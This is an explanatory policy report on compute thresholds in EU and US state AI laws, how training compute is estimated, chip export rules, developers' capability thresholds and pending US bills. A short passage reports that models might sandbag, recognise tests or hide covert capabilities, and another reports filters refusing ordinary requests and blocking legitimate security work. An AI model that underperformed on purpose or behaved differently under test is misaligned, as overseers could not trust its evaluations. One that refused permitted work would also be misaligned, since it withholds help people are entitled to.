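California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "frontier model" in nearly identical terms, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model,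 and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

| State | In force from | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Further duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | Publish a safety framework and summarise assessments of catastrophic risk |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California, and file a disclosure statement |
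| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours | As in New York, but with the framework, and a yearly outside audit, from January 2028 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed a frontier AI safety law in July. It takes effect in stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

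The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more compute than that. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no federal compute threshold now applies to developers.

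Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It mistakenly gives 10^25 FLOP as the EU's threshold for "general-purpose" models. The Commission's rough test is 10^23 FLOP, and general-purpose models carry lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright.

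### Why lawmakers count computation

A regulator can't run benchmarks or other tests on a model before it exists, but the developer has to reserve chips before training starts and so knows roughly how much computation the run will use. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify the Commission then if it will pass 10^25.

Computation also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which the Commission considers reasonably easy to estimate. The Commission also considered listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose, but decided that a precise list was not feasible. It calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for ability. The Act's preamble, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, describes computation as one of several relevant approximations and the threshold as an initial one.

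### Two ways to count

The Commission accepts any method of counting that is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. One works from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

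The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the run achieves. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and failures repeatedly interrupt large runs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

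Meta published enough about that model to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at the precision Meta used.

| Method | Training computation |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |
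| Chip-hours at peak speed | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours at the speed on Nvidia's data sheet | 2.2 × 10^26 |

All four figures exceed the EU's threshold. But anyone who leaves out utilisation gets a figure above the American threshold too, and would wrongly conclude that Meta had trained a frontier model, when it had used less than 40% of the necessary computation. The last row is higher still because it uses the speed on Nvidia's data sheet, 1,979 trillion operations a second. That speed assumes that half the numbers in the calculation are zeros in a particular pattern, which isn't the case in ordinary training runs.

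The first and third rows together imply a utilisation of about 35%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the main run, and the difference presumably comes from time lost to restarts and chip-hours spent on other stages of training. The 50% in the second row is the value the Commission uses in its examples. For Llama, it overestimates compute by 45%, which is just outside the Commission's margin of error, so a developer near a threshold should measure utilisation rather than assume it.

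The formula with parameters and tokens suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but it can overstate compute for the many recent models that use only a fraction of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula correctly gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the parameters in use, but 6.0 × 10^25 if it counts all of them, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

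Developers also have to decide which operations to count. To save memory, some training software discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can raise the number of operations the chips perform by a third. The Commission tells developers to exclude these repeated calculations. The definitions in the three state laws do not address them, so a training run that the formula puts at 8 × 10^25 operations could be under the threshold or just over it, depending on how a court interprets "computing power".

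The Commission's other choices follow a rough principle that computation counts if it improved the model directly. A developer who generates 100 practice examples privately and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. Failed experiments don't count, even when the staff learned from them, and neither do safety tests.

### Why equal computation gives unequal capability

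In 2022, DeepMind compared two of its language models that had used about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60% for Gopher, because DeepMind had divided the computation better between model size and training data.

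Improvements like this accumulate. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the pace has held, a model with the same performance as one that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need about 4 × 10^23 now, and could fall below the threshold by a factor of more than 20. Given the range of halving times, that factor could be anywhere from 6 to almost 150.

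Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link further. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. Reinforcement learning brought it to 47% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model brought it to 72.6%. The small model benefits from the computation used to train the large one, but the Commission doesn't count that computation toward the small model's total. It does count the computation used to generate the answers if they aren't public, but this amount is tiny. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens, or one fifty-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

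New York's original law addressed this problem by covering models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition has no such clause.

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning, better tools and better prompts can also improve a model as much as several times the original training computation would, at a small fraction of the cost. All four laws count a developer's own later training but mostly leave out improvements by others. In the EU, for example, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer only if it uses more than about a third of the original computation. None of the laws counts the computation that a model uses to answer, although increasing that alone raised the o3 preview's score on ARC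 Prize's puzzles by 12 points.

### Whether a threshold works as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that was outperformed in 2024 by Llama 3 8B, which took about a fifth of the computation to train by the formula above. She also objects that governments rarely explain which danger a threshold is meant to address. A biological model can be hazardous at a scale that would be harmless for a chatbot. If governments use thresholds anyway, she would prefer that they adjust them as the field changes and make them part of a wider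 index of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that computation is a crude measure of risk. They would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would choose safeguards based on tests of the model itself. They argue that no other measure has the same combination of advantages for that purpose. Developers know it in advance, outsiders can partly verify it from chip purchases and electricity use, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. A compute threshold also excludes small companies, since large training runs are expensive. Llama's chip-hours would have cost about $62 million at $2 an hour.

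Much of Hooker's evidence is compatible with this narrower defence. If Falcon 180B had passed the threshold, its developer would have filled in some forms for a mediocre model, which is a tolerable mistake. Capable models that fall below the threshold are a more serious problem, because the filter gives nobody a reason to look at them. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the EU's threshold compute but rivalled the leading American chat models of the day on many benchmarks. Two months after the model's release, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the threshold.

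A defender of compute thresholds can answer that the companies with the most computation still tend to reach a new ability first, so a regulator who watches them will learn about it before models trained with less computation catch up. This supports keeping the threshold as an early-warning system, but not treating a model below it as safe, especially once the ability in question is a year old.

### How chipmakers met the letter of the export rules

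American limits on chip exports to China have shown for longer what happens when a rule relies on advertised specifications. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began to require a licence for chips with both an arithmetic score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The arithmetic score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

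Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with an arithmetic score of 4,992 and a data exchange rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with the H100.

| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic score | Speed of links to other chips | Speed of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
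| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

Slower links make it harder to train a model on thousands of chips, but engineers can work around much of the difficulty. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with software written to keep the chips busy while data moved between them.

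The department closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, and added limits on the score per square millimetre of chip to catch smaller but equally advanced designs. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions began for chips of its kind.

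The H20's arithmetic score is less than a sixth of the H100's, which is a fair guide to how the chips compare in training but a bad guide to how well they run a finished model. To write each new token, a chip has to read all the parameters in use from its memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, this reading takes an H20 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 21 milliseconds, so for a single user the restricted H20 writes about 57 tokens a second and the banned H100 about 48. The H100 becomes faster when each reading of the memory serves many users, which in this simplified case happens at about 22 users. As models began to write long chains of reasoning before answering, running them became a larger share of all AI computation, and the H20 became more valuable than its score implied.

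In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, citing its memory and link speeds, but it relented in July. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualifies for that review, although its score is more than three times the level that required a licence in 2022. The new rule does count memory speed, which the 2022 and 2023 formulas left out.

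Chips are easier to redesign around a limit than models are. Nvidia could slow a link without changing the rest of the chip, whereas a developer who halves the training computation usually gets a weaker model. Distillation is the closest equivalent for developers, since it reduces the computation counted toward the legal threshold much more than it reduces ability.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to update the 10^25 threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown at least fourfold a year. If the threshold is meant to single out the frontier, as it roughly did in December 2023, it should have risen to about 6 × 10^26 by now. To catch every model as capable as the ones it caught then, it should have fallen to about 4 × 10^23, less than a thousandth of the first figure.

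The Commission's reading of the Act favours the higher figure. The Commission states in its guidelines that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" will change as the most advanced models improve. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can make the change without new legislation. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

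California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change them. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if a rule will cover them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold meets those criteria better than a test of ability, so if the department proposes a change, it will probably be a new compute threshold.

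Other criteria can catch models that a compute threshold misses. The Commission may place a model below 10^25 in the systemic-risk class after considering a list of factors, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. The list includes parameters, data, computation, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Computation doesn't measure how widely a model is used, and an unremarkable model can do widespread harm if thousands of companies depend on it. But user numbers are known only after release, and each designation takes staff time at an institution that LexisNexis describes as under-resourced.

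Criteria based on money mostly reduce the number of developers a law covers. The $500 million revenue test in the American laws exempts a small company that trains a very large model from publishing a safety framework, even though the company's size doesn't make the model less dangerous. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency identify models by a classified test of their hacking ability instead of by computation, but developers take part voluntarily.

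Letting developers rebut the presumption helps with the opposite mistake, when a threshold catches a model that poses little risk. In the EU, a developer notifying the Commission about a model can argue that it is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

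This makes a higher error rate in the threshold more tolerable, and it suits a case like Falcon 180B. The weakness is that the company running the test benefits from a low score. A developer who uses a poor harness and a small token budget could produce an honest score that makes a strong model look ordinary. The Commission could ask for scores at several budgets to guard against this. A developer who wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially, but the guidelines don't make clear whether a much better harness, built by outsiders after release, would count.

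## Capability thresholds and the cost of errors in each direction

A FLOP count can identify models that deserve a closer look, but it can't show what to look for or how to respond. AI companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds for this, with duties that begin once a model gets too close to a dangerous ability. Developers can't safely check whether a beginner could build a real weapon with a model's help, so they rely on proxy tests and need a margin because those tests are imperfect.

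### From a described ability to a duty

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but in May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

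| Framework | Example of a threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain filters, monitoring and protection against theft of the model |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Have safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model could open new routes to severe harm | Have safeguards in place during development too |
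| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | Carry out a response plan, including tighter security |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines, mainly by capability | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model is unlikely to cross the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google responded by testing more often. The margin between the two levels has to be larger when progress is faster. If a dangerous ability grows like METR's time horizons, doubling every 3.6 months, it grows 1.8-fold between tests three months apart and 3.2-fold between tests six months apart. Weak elicitation would require additional margin.

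Developers have found such margins hard to establish. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step.

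Anthropic's current policy doesn't fix the tests in advance, because the company says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company can therefore drop a test that has become too easy, but outsiders no longer know beforehand what result would count against it.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, and it now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

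### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

One genuine success on a sound test can show that a model has an ability, but to show that the model lacks it, an evaluator has to argue that nobody could get a success with a better harness, more computation or more attempts.

Passing a test may still be weak evidence of real danger, because the task may be broken or may leave out the hard part. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of virology laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. Models already did very well on written biology tests, but about 5% of the participants with a model completed the main sequence, compared with 7% of the others. So few people finished that the trial can't exclude a real benefit. Its pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

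Failures are even harder to interpret. If an agent fails at an attack 100 times out of 100, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3%. But an attacker who also makes 100 attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that upper limit to 5%, the evaluator would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the harness and token budget tested.

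A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research area. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the weaker set of safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give dangerous help with biological weapons. In one small trial, people using the model scored 63% on a written plan for acquiring such a weapon, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The trial tested only written plans, so it didn't establish the ability either. But Anthropic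 decided that it could no longer clearly rule the ability out, as it had for earlier models, and switched on the stronger safeguards.

OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. A model meets that threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

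Some thresholds may have no adequate test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in computation and a 3-fold gain in efficiency, or 9-fold progress, so doubling the rate would mean about 81-fold progress in a year.

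In early February 2026, before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic had a separate, lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It said that even ruling this out required more subjective judgments than it would like. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the current threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet that threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. But the statement to investors is a forecast, so no test of Mythos 5.2 could confirm or refute it.

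### How likely is likely enough

Suppose the probability that a model has a dangerous ability is p, and that missing the ability costs R times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost of waiting is p × R and the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Acting is the better choice when

p > 1 / (1 + R).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. That threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally harmful.

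The same test result can therefore justify different decisions. In a hypothetical case, a government agency wants to know whether a model can break into hospital networks, and a hospital wants to use the model to test its own defences. The agency considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, while the hospital considers buying a useless model as bad as passing up a useful one. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability. The test passes 60% of capable models, missing the rest because of weak elicitation, and 10% of incapable ones.

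| Evidence | Probability that the model has the ability | Agency requires safeguards? | Hospital buys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | Yes | No |
| The model passes | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| The model fails | 16% | Yes | No |

The hospital should follow the test. The agency learns something from the test but would require safeguards whatever the result, so the test doesn't help it make that decision. A model's failure would reassure the agency only if the test missed no more than about 10% of capable models, instead of 40%. Fixing the tasks that incapable models wrongly pass would help much less, because even with no false passes, a model that failed would have a 15% chance of being capable. An agency that wants to rule out a danger should therefore spend its money on elicitation first.

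The figure of 20 is an assumption. If it were 10, the agency should act above 9%, and if it were 100, above 1%. Safeguards also don't prevent all harm, and if they prevent only half as much as assumed, the 5% threshold doubles to about 10%.

Safeguards differ in how burdensome they are, so they needn't all have the same threshold. Monitoring whose burden is a hundredth of the harm it would prevent is worthwhile if that harm has a 1% probability, whereas a delay whose burden is a quarter of the harm needs a probability of 25%. OpenAI's first steps with Astra were mostly of the less burdensome kind, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of all the model's agents. Anthropic took a much more burdensome step on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release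 of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### The price of false alarms

If an agency imposes safeguards on models that each have exactly a 1/21 probability of being dangerous, it will restrict, on average, 20 harmless models for every dangerous one. This follows from the rule, but the developers and users of the harmless models may not accept it.

Some precautions inconvenience users only slightly. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers reported that filters against dangerous chemical and biological requests made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one request in 260, and used 24% more computation. Astra's restrictions at launch were more disruptive because they blocked even the proof-of-concept exploits that security staff use to check whether their own systems are vulnerable.

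Inflated scores make this worse. If leaked answers lead an agency to believe that the probability is 10% when the evidence supports only 2%, it will act when even its own cautious rule wouldn't justify acting. The harm from a missed danger can justify acting on a low probability, but that probability still has to be estimated carefully. Regulators who worry about missing dangers therefore need audits as much as buyers do.

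False alarms can also make people less likely to believe later warnings. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because of possible misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If lost trust doubles the harm from a false alarm, the agency's threshold should rise from 5% to 9%.

A company may even profit from exaggerating its model's dangers, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Anthropic used an amendment to its share prospectus to announce that it had met its research threshold, and investors could read that as good news. This is a reason to want outside evidence, but there is less reason to suspect exaggeration when the company stands to lose by it. Pausing releases reduces sales, and a misleading prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

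### Dependable use or early warning

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against organising policy around capability. They argue that an ability affects the world only when people deploy it, and that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious, partly because it is unreliable. They conclude that society has more time to adapt than benchmark scores suggest.

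They also think that the best defences against misuse are often outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether they are a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning defences that help whichever forecast proves right. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, which directly challenges the rule above.

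The other side argues that governments can't wait for dependable deployment because some harms would come first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an evidence dilemma in which early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry should slow down enough to manage the risks, though he opposes stopping development altogether. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, place evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of development.

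Much of this disagreement depends on who is harmed when an AI system fails. Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about hospitals and banks, which lose money or patients when an agent fails one time in ten. But a criminal who attacks 1,000 networks can tolerate 900 failures. OpenAI's researchers also ran several agents at once despite their unreliability, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to protect against risks that arise inside AI companies.

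The objection to relying on probabilities also applies to inaction, because a government that does nothing has judged the probability too low to justify acting. A government needs only a defensible view on whether the probability is above or below the threshold for the safeguard in question, not a precise figure. When reasonable estimates run from 1% to 30%, the rule doesn't show whether to act, and resilience becomes more attractive. Resilience takes time to build, so the people building it, such as hospitals preparing for an attack, also need early warning.

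### What to report with a score

Evaluators can't choose one threshold for every reader, but they can publish the seven items readers need to form their own estimates. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are expected to include several of these items in their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish risk summaries that include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

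| Item | Why a reader needs it | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Customers may get a different one | Yes | Yes |
| Harness | A better one may raise the score | Yes, as part of elicitation | No |
| Token and time budget | The score may still have been rising | Partly | No |
| Number of attempts | One success in ten differs from ten in ten | Partly, as part of scoring | No |
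| Spread across runs | An average hides inconsistency | Not by name | No |
| Audit results | Tasks may be broken, leaked or open to cheating | Not by name | No |
| Human comparison | The score may be easy or hard for people to reach | Yes, where applicable | No |

The Code also calls for at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which would help the AI Office spot some broken tasks. It requires evaluators to elicit capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could. But signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta has refused. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation methods, criteria and results, but doesn't list these seven items. The full reports go to the AI Office, so a hospital choosing a model may see only a summary.

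Publishing all of this would take little effort, since a developer that ran a test properly already knows the harness, budget and number of attempts. Developers have good reason to withhold the tasks used to test dangerous abilities, but disclosing a token budget gives an attacker little help. The number of failed attempts and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped are particularly important for ruling an ability out.

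### Who would do the testing under the American bills

No US federal law yet sets capability thresholds or requires these tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

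The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use matters because some of the strongest models may never go on sale. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

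Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. These may be easier to staff than a government laboratory, but a verifier that depends on a few AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient with them. Anthropic's policy addresses this problem by excluding outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers.

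A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November proposals, with their embedded evaluators and speed limits, are closer to the SAFE AI Act.

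Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and timing its biggest problem. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. At METR's current rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Evaluators who wrote their tests when the bill passed would probably have to replace most of them before any became compulsory. The White House is moving faster, and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
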